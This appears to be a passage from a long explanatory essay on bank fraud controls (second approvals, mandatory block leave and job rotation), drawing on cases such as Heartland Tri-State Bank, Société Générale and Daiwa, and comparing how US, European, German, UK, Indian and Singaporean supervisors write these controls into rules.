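Between 30 May and 7 July 2023, Shan Hanes, the chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas, initiated ten wire transfers totalling $47.1 million to a cryptocurrency account in his own name. The bank, in a town of about 2,000 people, had roughly $139 million in assets that March. Hanes was apparently the victim of a scam that persuades people to invest ever larger sums in a fake scheme. The money went to the scammers, and regulators closed the bank on 28 July. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) describes how the transfers got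 through.

The payments looked unusual. They ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million, whereas only one of the 16 wires the bank sent in April 2022 was above $1 million. The requests named a cryptocurrency platform, an odd destination for a farm lender's money. The bank also had to borrow heavily to make the payments, though it had owed other institutions nothing in March.

Heartland limited each sender to $5 million in wires a day until 24 June, when its board cut the limit to $3 million and approved a policy requiring more than one employee for each wire. Three of the seven wires sent before the change exceeded the old limit, and all three sent afterwards exceeded the new one. The inspector general found that employees had followed the dual-control requirement but ignored the limits. The approvers, who included the chief financial officer, all worked for Hanes. He had been at the bank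 and its predecessor for about 30 years, was one of the larger shareholders in its parent company, and was prominent in the town.

Examiners called Hanes a "dominant official" in 2017 and 2022 but did not think this was necessarily a concern at a small bank. They also found the bank's separation of duties and dual controls sound at every examination from 2017 to 2022. Checking that a bank requires two approvals evidently does little to show whether the second person could refuse the chief executive.

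Recognising a dominant official also has little effect if it does not change what supervisors do. At another bank, which failed in January 2025, examiners repeatedly noted the risk of a chief executive holding several roles but did not designate him a dominant official. Supervisory staff later thought the designation would have been appropriate but would not have changed what they did, according to Orrick (2026).

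Bank regulators interviewed about Heartland suggested tiered approval, in which the requester's rank and the amount determine who must approve a transfer. They also suggested requiring board approval for any exception to the wire policy. The inspector general thought that board approval might have prevented the transfers, but he formally recommended only raising awareness of cryptocurrency scams and training examiners to recognise them. That seems too narrow, because a chief executive who wanted the money for some other reason could have used the same obedient staff.

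Board approval would have put the request before six outside directors, out of nine, whom Hanes did not employ. They were mostly farmers and local business owners, and some might have deferred to him too, but they did not need to understand cryptocurrency to ask why a bank with $13.7 million in capital was sending out $10 million. The other bank that processed Heartland's wires could also have been a check if it had been instructed to call an outside director about any payment above the limit.

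Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement and was sentenced to more than 24 years in prison, according to RegReport's *Ex-CEO of failed Kansas bank prohibited from financial institutions after cryptocurrency scheme* (2024). The chief financial officer did not alert regulators until 21 July, two weeks after the last wire.

### What a real second approval needs

The four cases suggest five conditions for a second approval:

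| Condition | Bangladesh Bank | Punjab National Bank | Bybit | Heartland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different person approves | Failed | Failed | Met | Met |
| Separate device and credential | Failed | Failed | Met | Apparently met |
| Independent view of the action | Failed | Failed | Failed | Met |
| No path around the approval | Met | Failed | Met | Failed for the limits |
| Freedom to refuse | Nobody to ask | Nobody to ask | Met | Failed |

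Bybit is the clearest evidence that a single condition matters, because the exchange seems to have met all the others. Heartland is nearly as clear evidence that approvers must be free to refuse. Bangladesh Bank and Punjab National Bank failed in several ways, so we can't tell which single fix would have prevented their losses.

A computer checks only credentials, so it treats two logins as two people even when one thief holds both. Passwords are a poor basis for dual control because employees can share them and intruders can copy them. A physical security key that its owner must touch is better, provided the two approvers also use different devices. If both log in on one machine, an intruder who controls that machine may be able to act as either of them.

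For an independent view, the approver needs to see both the customer's original instruction and what the system is about to do. A second screen that draws its data from the bank's outgoing message would show the latter. The approver also needs a way to ask questions outside the system, given what happened to the New York Fed's queries.

A bank can test whether an approval can be bypassed by trying to complete the action without it, including through emergency procedures, old terminals and administrators' accounts. Changes to the approval rule need at least as much protection as the largest payment. Otherwise an administrator can reduce the number of approvers from two to one, send the money, and change the setting back. Bybit's signers lost control of the whole wallet by approving a single transaction, in which attackers had disguised a change of control as an ordinary transfer.

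The approver's freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to test. The approver should not report to the requester, and any refusal should go to someone outside their chain of command. If nobody has ever refused a senior manager's request, this may be because the requests contained no mistakes or because approvers did not feel able to point them out.

### Does a determined pair always win?

The two people required for an approval can defeat the control by colluding. Société Générale's inspectors suspected that one of Kerviel's checkers had helped him. Despite this weakness, dual control may still stop some experienced fraudsters.

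The thieves in these cases mostly avoided having to persuade an independent approver. The intruders at Bangladesh Bank and Bybit did not need any approver to agree to a theft, and Hanes could rely on his rank. At Punjab National Bank, the alleged collusion was between officials and customers, and the guarantees bypassed the person who should have approved them. These methods were presumably easier than recruiting an accomplice. If a bank blocks them, a thief has to recruit one, which carries its own risk.

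Suppose a dishonest employee approaches colleagues one at a time. Each agrees to help with probability a, reports the approach with probability b, and otherwise refuses and keeps quiet. If the employee continues until someone agrees or reports, the chance of finding an accomplice first is

a / (a + b)

With a at 5 percent and b at 20 percent, that is one in five. If the scheme needs two accomplices, it falls to one in 25. Real thieves do better because they don't ask at random. They choose a friend, someone in debt, or someone who already bends the rules. A bank can remove much of that advantage by assigning the approver at random. If there are ten possible approvers and the thief has recruited one, the request goes to an honest person nine times out of ten.

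A conspiracy also has to last, which is harder with more accomplices. If each accomplice has a 2 percent chance every month of confessing, quarrelling or getting caught, a scheme with one accomplice has about a 62 percent chance of lasting two years, and one with two accomplices about 38 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and the alleged collusion at Punjab National Bank lasted nearly seven years. A longer scheme is more likely to be exposed only if someone examines the evidence it leaves.

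In its lawsuit, Bangladesh Bank alleges that accomplices used false names and fake driving licences to open five US dollar accounts in Manila in May 2015, almost nine months before the theft, with $500 in each. Four of the five welcome letters came back undeliverable that summer. The receiving bank's own rules required a response, but nobody acted on the letters, so the money still got through. The complaint names 20 people and companies, including bank staff, a money-transfer firm and casino operators. These are allegations, and the litigation was still under way ten years after the theft (*Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, New York Supreme Court, 2026). If they are accurate, the thieves needed many more people to collect the money than to get past the approvals, and any one of those people could have exposed them.

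An accomplice has little time to back out of a theft that is over in an afternoon. For unusually large wires, a bank can allow more time by holding an approved payment until the next day and notifying a third person who had no part in choosing the approver.

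## Mandatory leave and job rotation

Segregation of duties and dual control have to work while a dishonest employee is at the desk and able to explain away anything suspicious. Block leave gives that employee's work to someone else while they are away, and job rotation reassigns it permanently.

Employees normally choose when to go on holiday, can take their days one at a time, and may answer messages while away and leave difficult work until they return. These freedoms do little harm if the employee is honest, but a dishonest employee can use them all to keep a fraud hidden, so even a long holiday is not necessarily block leave.

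### The Federal Reserve's conditions

For banks supervised by the Federal Reserve, the conditions for mandatory leave come from the letter SR 96-37, *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996). It cites "recent events involving significant trading losses caused by illegal activities" without naming a bank, though Daiwa was probably one of those involved. In the Federal Reserve's order *In the Matter of The Daiwa Bank, Limited* (1995), supervisors had treated the New York branch's failure to detect its loss as evidence of unsafe practice.

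The letter has four conditions for employees in sensitive posts:

- They are away for at least two consecutive weeks.
- They cannot do their jobs during that time, either in person or electronically.
- The absence is long enough for all pending transactions to clear.
- Another employee processes their work each day.

The Federal Reserve expects each bank to decide which posts are sensitive, focusing on people who can execute transactions, sign for the bank or access its books, and on people who can influence others to do so. The last group would include a chief executive like Hanes at Heartland. Trading and wire transfer deserve particular attention, especially where the same staff also reconcile records.

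During the absence, the bank must cut off the employee's remote access, and colleagues must not carry out the employee's instructions. A bank can also meet the requirement by giving the employee a different assignment for the period, and a small bank might rotate assignments continuously. Managers may grant exceptions, but they should document each one and tell the internal auditors. The Federal Reserve's *Suggested Transmittal Letter*, the cover letter for banks, allows for "few exceptions".

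In October 2025 the Federal Reserve revised the guidance to remove references to reputational risk. The conditions for leave are still in force.

The argument for block leave assumes that most internal frauds need continual upkeep, that an absent employee can't do that upkeep remotely or through someone else, and that whoever takes over the work will see what the employee was hiding. If any of these assumptions is false in a particular case, the employee can come back after two weeks and carry on the fraud.

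### How much upkeep a fraud needs

According to the FDIC's examination manual, as quoted in BankersOnline's *What Is Required for Vacations by the FDIC?* (2014), a large embezzlement usually requires the embezzler to be constantly present to manipulate records and answer questions from customers and other employees.

Prosecutors counted 30,000 unauthorized transactions by Iguchi at Daiwa over eleven years, or about eleven every working day, according to Time's *A Blown Billion*. He almost never took more than two or three days' holiday at a time, The Independent reported. Kerviel reportedly took only four days off in 2007 (Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen*). Société Générale's inspectors thought that keeping up his invented trades was probably a major workload on top of his real job.

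Some frauds need attention much less often, though. Rusnak's invented options at Allfirst ran for about a month before he had to replace them. If he had created a new set the day before a two-week absence, they would still have been on the books when he returned. Kerviel closed his huge positions in index futures in August 2007 and again in November, so at times he had less to maintain, although he still had profits to hide.

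Many checks are also monthly. Société Générale, for instance, examined provisions only at the end of the month. If a check falls on one day in a 30-day month, a 14-day absence at a random time has a 47 percent chance of including it. An employee who chooses the dates can avoid a month-end check entirely by leaving on the 3rd and returning on the 17th. It therefore makes sense for the bank to choose the dates, or at least to require the absence to include the end of a month.

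The Federal Reserve's condition about pending transactions is meant to deal with this problem, and it can require a leave of much more than two weeks. At Allfirst it would have kept Rusnak away for about a month, until his last option expired. A bank that can't spare a trader for that long could instead assign someone else to confirm every open position with the other party on the first day of the leave. That would probably have exposed Rusnak's options within a day or two, since the Asian banks had no record of them.

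### Working while away

Unlike Iguchi and Kerviel, Rusnak took holidays, but Allfirst let him keep trading from his computer while he was away. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz pointed out that this defeated the purpose of the two-week rule. He also traded from home and at night. The bank did not control remote access to its systems, and nobody reviewed the monitoring that existed.

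Suspending the absent employee's login would have helped, but the investigators also found instances of password sharing in Allfirst's treasury. An employee on leave who knows a colleague's password can keep working after the bank has suspended his own login. The log will look normal because it will show the colleague, who was at work that day.

An accomplice can keep a fraud going while the perpetrator is on leave. Kerviel's trading assistant, who already entered some of the fictitious trades, could presumably have entered more if Kerviel had been away. The Federal Reserve's ban on carrying out an absent colleague's instructions protects against a trader directing an innocent assistant by phone, but not against an assistant who knows about the fraud and doesn't need instructions.

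Teams usually stagger their leave so that somebody is always available, which lets two people who share a secret keep it hidden during each other's absence. At National Australia Bank, where four currency-options traders hid losses together, any of them could have covered for any other. A bank could break up such an arrangement only by sending the whole group on leave at once or bringing in a replacement from another desk. Both options are expensive, so a bank might use them only where a few people control both a set of positions and the first checks on them.

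### What the replacement sees

The FDIC warns that the benefits of a leave policy may be "substantially, if not totally, eroded" if nobody takes over the absent person's duties. If colleagues put queries aside until a trader returns, he can still explain them away.

At Société Générale, one monthly comparison between the trading records and the accounts produced 13 alerts about Kerviel between March and October 2007, and the inspectors linked 12 of them directly to the fraud. Each time, staff accepted an explanation or a correction from Kerviel. Had an alert come while he was on leave, they would have had to ask a replacement who knew nothing about the trades and had no reason to invent a story.

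Those 12 alerts came over seven months, or one every two and a half weeks on average, and some came close together, so two weeks of leave could easily have passed without one. But a replacement would also have seen things that never triggered an alert, because running Kerviel's book would have meant looking every day at the trade database that his manager neglected.

The choice of replacement also matters. The obvious stand-in for Rusnak was the currency trader who sat next to him and served the bank's corporate customers. From June 2001 that trader also reported to Rusnak. A subordinate who finds something odd in the boss's positions has good reasons to wait and ask him about it. Someone senior from another team would have been a better replacement, but would have needed more time to understand the options positions.

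Even a good replacement may find nothing if the fraud is missing from the records. At Punjab National Bank, the false guarantees were not in the ledger, so anyone who took over the accused deputy manager's work would have seen normal accounts. Two weeks of leave would probably have revealed nothing unless a customer had asked for another guarantee during that time. The replacement might then have looked for an approved credit limit and discovered the fraud.

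### Reading an employee's reluctance to go

Iguchi's managers saw his short holidays as a sign of a strong work ethic. Daiwa officials concluded only after his confession that he had feared someone would discover his false accounts. At Société Générale, the manager two levels above Kerviel formally raised his reluctance to take leave four times, twice in annual appraisals. Kerviel repeatedly mentioned his father's death, and the manager accepted this as an explanation. After the losses, the French finance minister, Christine Lagarde, urged banks to watch for unusual behaviour, such as a trader who does not take holidays.

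Avoiding holidays is weak evidence of fraud by itself. Suppose that one trader in 1,000 is hiding fraud and avoids long holidays, and that 10 percent of honest traders also avoid them because they are ambitious or worried about losing clients. Among 1,000 traders, one fraudster and about 100 honest traders would avoid long holidays, so a trader who avoids them would have about a 1 percent chance of being a fraudster. A manager who accepts a personal explanation would therefore usually be right.

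A compulsory rule avoids this problem, because managers don't have to suspect anyone before sending them on leave. It also makes refusals more informative, because ambitious but honest traders will mostly go when they have no choice. Anyone who still fights to stay, or keeps asking for exceptions, stands out more, so internal auditors have good reason to review the list of exceptions. Kerviel's four warnings had no consequences because his managers treated leave as something to encourage rather than require.

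### How often leave would catch a fraud

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC both say that most frauds need the offender's presence, but neither quantifies this. The famous cases can't provide a figure either. Iguchi and Kerviel avoided long absences and Rusnak worked through his, so none of them took block leave as the Federal Reserve defines it. Their behaviour suggests that some fraudsters fear a long absence, which is some evidence that mandatory leave works, but it does not show what a replacement would have found.

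A bank or regulator could measure detection directly by assigning leave dates at random and comparing the number of serious errors and frauds discovered during leave with the number discovered in other two-week periods. Random dates would matter because employees who choose their own tend to take leave when little is happening. Serious frauds are rare, so the study would need a great many employees. It would also miss any fraud that leave had deterred.

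A modest chance of detection each year adds up over a long fraud. If each annual leave had a 20 percent chance of exposing Iguchi, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of eleven would expose him would be 1 − 0.8¹¹, or 91 percent. Later absences would add much less if, every year, an accomplice covered for him or the same replacement trusted him.

Mandatory leave usually comes too late to catch a short fraud. If an employee takes leave once a year, a fraud that starts at a random time will run for six months on average before the first absence. In January 2008, Kerviel took just over two weeks to build the position that lost Société Générale €6.4 billion, so leave could have helped only by exposing his earlier trades in 2007. Hanes sent all ten wires from Heartland in under six weeks, and his staff already knew about them.

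A theft that takes a single act is the clearest case in which mandatory leave gives little protection. The thieves at Bybit needed only one approved transaction. They were outsiders, but an employee who can move money irrevocably and then disappear also has no false records to maintain. Two weeks of leave protects the bank from that employee only during those two weeks, so it needs limits and a second approver for the rest of the year.

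### Rotation and the threat of a successor

Rotation is useful against frauds that need no attention for a few weeks and so can survive a mandatory leave. The Punjab National Bank official accused of sending the unrecorded guarantees had stayed in the same post for years. If the bank had moved him after three years, his successor would have received every later request for a guarantee and every question from a foreign bank. Knowing from the start that a successor was coming might also have deterred him.

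The best evidence that such a threat changes behaviour concerns honesty in lending rather than fraud. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a bank that regularly reassigned its business borrowers from one loan officer to another, while the officers stayed in their jobs. Their 2008 working paper describes the study in detail.

The bank was a large multinational operating in Argentina, and its policy recommended that no officer keep a client for more than three years. The data covered 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. Every month, officers rated each client's risk from 1 (safest) to 5. They also recommended how much to lend, so a bad rating could reflect badly on their own earlier decisions.

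Banks often reassign firms to a new officer because the firms are in trouble, so a simple comparison of firms before and after the change would be misleading. Hertzberg and colleagues used the three-year rule to avoid this problem. Each firm's three years began on a different date, so the end of the period had nothing to do with how the firm was doing. They also compared the officers' ratings with other banks' ratings of the same firms, taken from Argentina's public credit registry.

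During the first two years with a client, loan officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings and worse at predicting default. In the third year, as a handover became likely, the optimism disappeared. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1 at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third. The bank's lending decisions also became more responsive to the ratings.

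The same change occurred with clients who ended up staying with their officer after the third year, which suggests that the threat of a handover was enough to cause it. A separate computer-generated rating, based on the firms' accounts and repayment history, showed no such pattern, so it is less likely that the firms themselves had changed.

#### Why officers confessed

Hertzberg and colleagues attribute the results to the officers' concern for their careers. An officer who downgraded a client in the third year went on to manage 15 percent fewer firms. But if a successor exposed the bad news, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. New officers who reported bad news within six months of taking over suffered no career damage. The threat of exposure had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably already settled.

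A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Suppose half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out well with probability p, and a skilled officer notices when a client is in trouble with probability q. For unskilled officers, the probabilities are 1 − p and 1 − q. If an officer reports that a client is in trouble, the bank learns that the loan was bad but also that the officer noticed. The chance that this officer is skilled is then:

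(1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.65, this is 44 percent. Without rotation, the bank expects officers to keep quiet about bad news, so it learns nothing from their silence and its estimate stays at 50 percent. Officers therefore do better by hiding the problem. With rotation, a successor has a 50 percent chance of finding it, and the bank now assumes that an officer who had noticed would have reported it:

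| What the officer does | What happens next | Bank's estimate that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the problem | The bank knows already | 44% |
| Hides it, without rotation | Nothing comes out | 50% |
| Hides it, with rotation | The successor finds it | 19% |
| Hides it, with rotation | The successor finds nothing | 59% |

An officer who hides the problem and expects a successor averages 39 percent, which is worse than the 44 percent from reporting it. In this example, rotation makes reporting the better choice even though the successor misses half the problems.

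The opposite happened at the six Swiss banks, where loan officers proposed higher ratings when a second person had to approve them. One likely reason is that the Swiss reviewer just corrected the rating, so an officer risked little by proposing a high one, whereas in Argentina a successor's discovery damaged the officer's career. A second person seems to encourage honesty only when being corrected harms the first person.

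The threat may work less well on a fraudster. An Argentine officer who admitted bad news lost some clients but kept the job. A trader with a hidden loss can expect dismissal and perhaps prison, whether he confesses or a successor finds it. As the handover approaches, he may prefer to take a bigger gamble to try to win the money back. Rotation is therefore likely to be better at deterring people from starting a fraud than at persuading them to end one. Iguchi's fraud began as an attempt to cover up a $200,000 loss, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cashing out*. He might have reported the loss if he had known that someone else would take over his records within three years.

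### What the bank loses

An officer who has visited a firm for three years knows things its accounts don't show, such as whether its managers are competent and honest. Much of this is hard to write down, and the bank loses some of it when the client moves to another officer. Hertzberg and colleagues acknowledge this loss, and add that an officer who expects to keep a client longer may put more effort into learning about the firm. They could observe only a three-year rule, so we can't tell from their results whether two or five years would have been better.

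Rotation can also reduce effort. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) distinguishes hard information, which the employer can verify, from soft information, which it can't. When a loan that passed through two officers goes bad and the information about it is soft, the bank can't tell which officer to blame, so both have less reason to work hard on it. The paper's loan data show that rotation can harm performance as well as improve it.

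The distinction between hard and soft information helps in deciding which posts to rotate. Most of the information in a wire room or settlements team is hard. A new employee can check in the first week whether a payment matches the customer's instruction, so the bank loses little by moving those staff fairly often. Business lending depends more on soft information, so it makes sense to leave loan officers with their clients for longer and have the officers record what they know before a handover. A trading desk is somewhere in between, because anyone can compare its positions with a broker's statement, but pricing unusual options takes experience.

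Rotation creates its own risk if people move between the functions that a bank is trying to separate. Leeson had worked in settlements, Kerviel in the middle office and Iguchi in securities custody before they became traders, and all three used what they had learned in those jobs. A bank can avoid much of this risk by rotating people within the back office or within trading, but not between the two. If someone does cross over, the bank should remove their old access on the day of the move, which Daiwa failed to do with Iguchi.

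## How bank supervisors wrote these controls into rules

Few of these controls appear in any statute. Legislatures usually require banks to have adequate internal controls, and supervisors then explain what they consider adequate. A US bank that lets a trader skip his two weeks of leave has probably not broken the law, but its supervisor can still press it to change.

Statutes and the regulations that supervisors make under them are the most binding texts. Guidance is less binding. It describes what a supervisor considers sound practice, and a bank may depart from it with good reason. Examination manuals have even less formal force because they instruct the supervisor's own staff, but banks read them closely to learn what examiners will ask. International standards are not binding until a country adopts them.

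Under regulations that US agencies adopted in 2021, guidance does not have the force of law, and examiners should not criticise a bank simply for failing to follow it. An examiner who finds a control missing therefore has to explain why its absence is unsafe at that bank, or which law it breaks.

### The United States

Congress ordered regulators to set safety and soundness standards in 1991, after a wave of bank and savings-and-loan failures. The agencies issued them jointly in 1995 as the Interagency Guidelines Establishing Standards for Safety and Soundness. Under these guidelines, every bank with federal deposit insurance should have clear lines of authority, effective risk assessment, accurate reports and adequate procedures to safeguard assets, all suited to its size and activities. The guidelines do not specify which duties to separate or how long employees should be away from work.

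A statute lets regulators enforce these guidelines. A regulator can require a bank that falls short to submit a written plan. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan or does not carry it out, the regulator can order it to fix the problem.

The specific controls appear in the manuals for examiners. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004) recommends arranging duties so that no one person dominates a transaction from beginning to end. For example, a loan officer should not pay out loan funds.

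The FDIC's standard for leave is unusually broad. According to the passage that BankersOnline quotes, all banks should have a policy under which officers and employees are away for at least two consecutive weeks, whether or not their posts are sensitive. BankersOnline's *Bankers time* explains that if a bank's policy falls short, examiners should encourage the board to review and approve the actual policy and its exceptions every year. A small bank can therefore keep a one-week rule if its directors approve it annually.

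The 2001 internal control handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists segregation of duties among the controls examiners should look for, along with two consecutive weeks away each year for people in sensitive positions. The Federal Reserve's 1996 letter on required absences also focuses on sensitive positions. Neither text makes leave a legal requirement. According to BankersOnline's *Why Two Weeks?*, when a banker asked where to find the two-week rule, a contact at the Federal Reserve checked with its lawyers and reported that no law or Federal Reserve regulation covered vacations.

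Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is binding law, but it covers only internal control over financial reporting. Congress passed the act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of a listed company to assess these controls every year, and the outside auditors of larger companies to give their own opinion on them. It does not apply to unlisted banks, and smaller or newly listed companies can avoid the expense of the auditor's opinion.

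The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not require segregation of duties by name, but it gives companies a strong reason to adopt it. If one employee can both create and approve entries in the ledger, the auditors will ask what stops that person from falsifying the accounts. If managers find a gap serious enough to count as a material weakness, they can't report that the company's controls are effective. Section 404 gives companies much less reason to require block leave, because an auditor can be satisfied with the year's accounts without knowing which employees took leave.

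#### FINRA's notice on rogue trading

FINRA, the industry body that regulates US broker-dealers, published guidance in April 2008 after what it called several recent cases of unauthorised trading in the US and abroad. FINRA's *Unauthorized Proprietary Trading* (2008) does not name Société Générale, but much of the advice fits that case closely. It asks firms to:

- watch for traders who cancel or correct many trades, or repeatedly do so with the same counterparty;
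- compare a trader's positions with the margin and collateral payments they produce;
- reconsider whether trades with affiliated companies should escape the usual controls;
- remove an employee's back-office access when that employee moves to a trading desk.

Some of the firms FINRA consulted had gone further and barred traders from entering any cancellations or corrections. At Société Générale, this rule would have forced Kerviel to ask someone else to remove each invented trade before its confirmation came due. It might not have stopped him, since his assistant was in the operations division, but it would have created many more requests for someone to question.

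FINRA also advised firms to limit what employees know about how the firm monitors them. For instance, if a firm divides its monitoring by product, a trader who knows this can spread false trades across several products so that no single reviewer sees them all. But honest employees may need to know what the controls are for, so secrecy makes most sense for details such as the size of trade that triggers a review.

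FINRA reported that a growing number of firms required people in sensitive jobs to take leave, typically for ten consecutive trading days, without physical or electronic access. It warned that repeated requests for exemptions were a red flag. In one recent case, the firm had such a policy, but the trader had not taken the full leave for several years. FINRA accepted that the policy would not suit every firm, but said that firms without one should find another way to review traders who had not taken a long holiday in the past year.

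The notice covers broker-dealers and describes practices that FINRA suggested they consider. FINRA said it did not intend to create a safe harbour, so a firm that adopts all of them can still be punished. It also reminded firms that unauthorised trading can break the rules even when it makes money, for example if it involves false records. Rewarding a trader for an unauthorised profit encourages further attempts, which may lose money.

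### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, has no power over any bank, but national supervisors help write its texts and then use them in their own countries. In 1998 it published a framework for internal control, drawing on large losses that banks had recently suffered through poor controls. One of the framework's thirteen principles is that banks should segregate duties appropriately. They should identify areas where responsibilities might conflict, reduce the conflicts and have someone independent monitor any that remain.

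The committee's principles for operational risk (the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events) are more specific. In the March 2021 version, the committee warns that giving one person or team conflicting duties, without dual control or some other countermeasure, can allow them to hide losses. It also recommends regular reconciliation and a policy that staff take at least two consecutive weeks of leave.

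Another recommendation is to look for businesses whose returns seem out of line with their risks. Leeson's arbitrage business at Barings would have failed that test. The principles apply to all banks, but the committee expects supervisors to consider each bank's size and complexity.

### Europe

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), which the European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced in 2011, wrote the most detailed European text on rogue trading. It published its *Guidelines on the management of operational risks in market-related activities* in October 2010, after studying earlier losses. Market-related activities are trading and the work that supports it. The guidelines' legal basis was a provision in the EU's banking directive that required robust governance and adequate internal controls, in proportion to a bank's activities.

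The guidelines contain seventeen principles on governance, internal controls and reporting. According to MLex's *Committee of European Banking Supervisors Statement* (2010), they call for banks to limit how much each trader can buy and sell, record conversations about trades, and have systems that warn of breaches. They also call for banks to monitor the nominal value of trades, which is their full size before any offsetting. This was sensible after Société Générale, where Kerviel's invented trades made his net position look small but doubled the total nominal value.

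#### What the banks objected to

CEBS consulted twice before it settled the text. Its *Feedback statement on the consultation paper on the management of operational risks* (2010) records its answers to the first round. Most of the banks and associations that replied supported the aim, but some found the draft too detailed. One objected that nobody can "guarantee" segregation of duties, so CEBS changed the word to "provide for". Others wanted to keep control staff inside individual business lines, where they would understand the products better. CEBS allowed this provided it left no gaps between the control units. It had seen such gaps in earlier rogue-trading cases.

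The main objection to two weeks of leave was that national labour law might not allow an employer to impose it. CEBS replied that a bank could use a "desk holiday" instead, in which the employee stays at work but has no access to front-office systems. This solves the legal problem but somewhat weakens the control, since the trader is still there to explain away a strange entry.

CEBS addressed the guidelines to national supervisors, who had to adopt them or explain why not. The deadline was the end of June 2011, according to *Cebs issues finalised guidelines on op risk in market activities*. The article also quotes Sam Lee, head of operational risk in Europe at Royal Bank of Canada, who thought the text left national regulators "wiggle room" to go further. Smaller and less complex banks could use less sophisticated arrangements.

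These 2010 trading guidelines appear to be still in force. *Applicability of the Guidelines of the Committee of European Banking Supervisors*, an answer published by the EBA, states that guidelines from the EBA's predecessor apply unless they have been expressly repealed. That answer concerned a different set of guidelines, but in April 2024 the EBA rejected a question specifically about the trading guidelines because it considered the matter already answered.

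The EBA's own guidelines on internal governance, last revised in 2021, are broader, covering the whole bank and putting its management body in charge of internal control. They require control functions to be independent of the businesses they check, and treat segregation of duties as one way to manage conflicts of interest. The EBA made the 2021 revision to match changes in EU banking law, rather than in response to one trader's losses. It began consulting on another revision in August 2025, again because the law had changed.

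#### Germany

Germany has gone further than most countries in specifying how a bank should be organised. In October 1995, eight months after Barings collapsed, the German supervisor issued minimum requirements for trading. In 2005 BaFin, the present supervisor, combined these with other requirements in a circular called MaRisk (minimum requirements for risk management). The circular explains how BaFin interprets the organisational duties in Germany's Banking Act, so a bank that ignores it risks breaching the act.

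Under the 2024 version of MaRisk, a bank must separate trading from risk control and settlement at every level, including the management board, so the board member in charge of trading can't also run the department that checks it. Allfirst could not have met this requirement, since its treasurer was in charge of all three functions. A bank may relax the separation at board level if its trading as a whole poses no material risk.

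MaRisk also applies a form of the four-eyes principle to lending by requiring both the front office and a department independent of it to approve any loan that carries significant risk. It requires banks to hand each trader's positions to another employee for at least ten consecutive trading days a year, during which the trader must have no access to them. This deals with the labour-law problem because the bank has to replace the trader but doesn't have to make him take leave.

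#### The UK after Société Générale

In response to Société Générale's losses, FSA supervisors spoke informally to about 50 of the largest trading banks in London. In March 2008 the FSA then published an issue of its newsletter, *Market Watch*, on what firms should consider when reviewing their defences, including segregation of duties, suspense accounts (where banks hold unexplained items) and access to computer systems. The issue contained 17 questions and recommendations, according to *FSA releases systems and controls questions on SG rogue trading incident*.

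The FSA recommended that firms encourage or require traders to take two-week holidays, according to Finextra's *FSA warns on rogue trader risks*. It also proposed desk holidays, but in a weaker sense than CEBS used the term. A colleague would temporarily take over valuing the trader's positions, and the trader could presumably keep trading.

Shortly before the newsletter gave this mild advice, the FSA was concerned that some London banks were not enforcing two consecutive weeks of leave, according to The Independent's *Trading security* (2008). On later visits it found that firms were improving their controls but still had work to do on mandatory leave, computer access, and cancelled and corrected trades (*FSA market watch letter focuses on market abuse controls*). Adoboli began hiding trades at UBS in London in December 2008.

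The newsletter was not binding, but the FSA did not need it to punish UBS. The regulator relied on general principles in its rulebook, one of which requires a firm to take reasonable care to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively. That principle is broad enough that it can cover almost any serious control failure, including one that no newsletter has mentioned.

### India's surprise leave, and Singapore

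The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has gradually tightened its rule on mandatory leave, mainly because banks did not follow earlier versions. In 2015 it complained that banks were not implementing the rule effectively. It told them to send staff in sensitive posts on leave for "say 10 working days" a year. Its examples of sensitive areas included treasury, currency chests (vaults that store banknotes for the central bank) and risk modelling. The leave had to be unannounced only for staff in "highly sensitive" posts.

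In July 2021 the RBI replaced that circular with *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation*. The leave now had to last at least ten working days and come without warning. The rule covered commercial banks and many co-operative banks, which had six months to comply, according to PSU Watch. Employees on leave may not have physical or virtual access to anything related to their work except the general corporate email. That exception is understandable, but an absent employee could use email to tell a colleague what to do.

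In late 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) replaced earlier circulars with 244 consolidated directions, as SCC Online's *RBI's Comprehensive Framework of 244 Directions* (2025) describes. Unlike the American texts, these directions are binding. Those for commercial banks still require mandatory leave, and the RBI requires each bank's board to approve the list of sensitive positions.

Employees who know the dates of their block leave in advance can prepare for it, as Rusnak could have done at Allfirst. Telling them on the morning the leave starts gives them no time to prepare, but it also prevents a proper handover to the replacement, and staff can't plan a family holiday around it. The timing must also be hard to predict. If the bank always sends the treasury team away in the same quiet month, employees will soon work it out.

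Singapore relies more on guidance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on internal controls, which apply to financial institutions generally, call for adequate segregation of duties. They do not have the force of law, but the authority considers how well an institution follows them when assessing its risk, so ignoring them can bring closer supervision.

### The leave rules compared

| Text | Minimum absence | Who is covered | Legal force |
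|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC manual | Two consecutive weeks | All officers and employees | Examiner expectation; the board can approve a different policy |
| Federal Reserve letter, 1996 | Two consecutive weeks, or longer if transactions are pending | Sensitive posts | Guidance |
| OCC handbook, 2001 | Two consecutive weeks a year | Sensitive posts | Examiner expectation |
| FINRA notice, 2008 | Typically ten consecutive trading days | Sensitive jobs at broker-dealers | Suggested practice |
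| FSA newsletter, 2008 | Two consecutive weeks | Traders in the UK | Recommendation |
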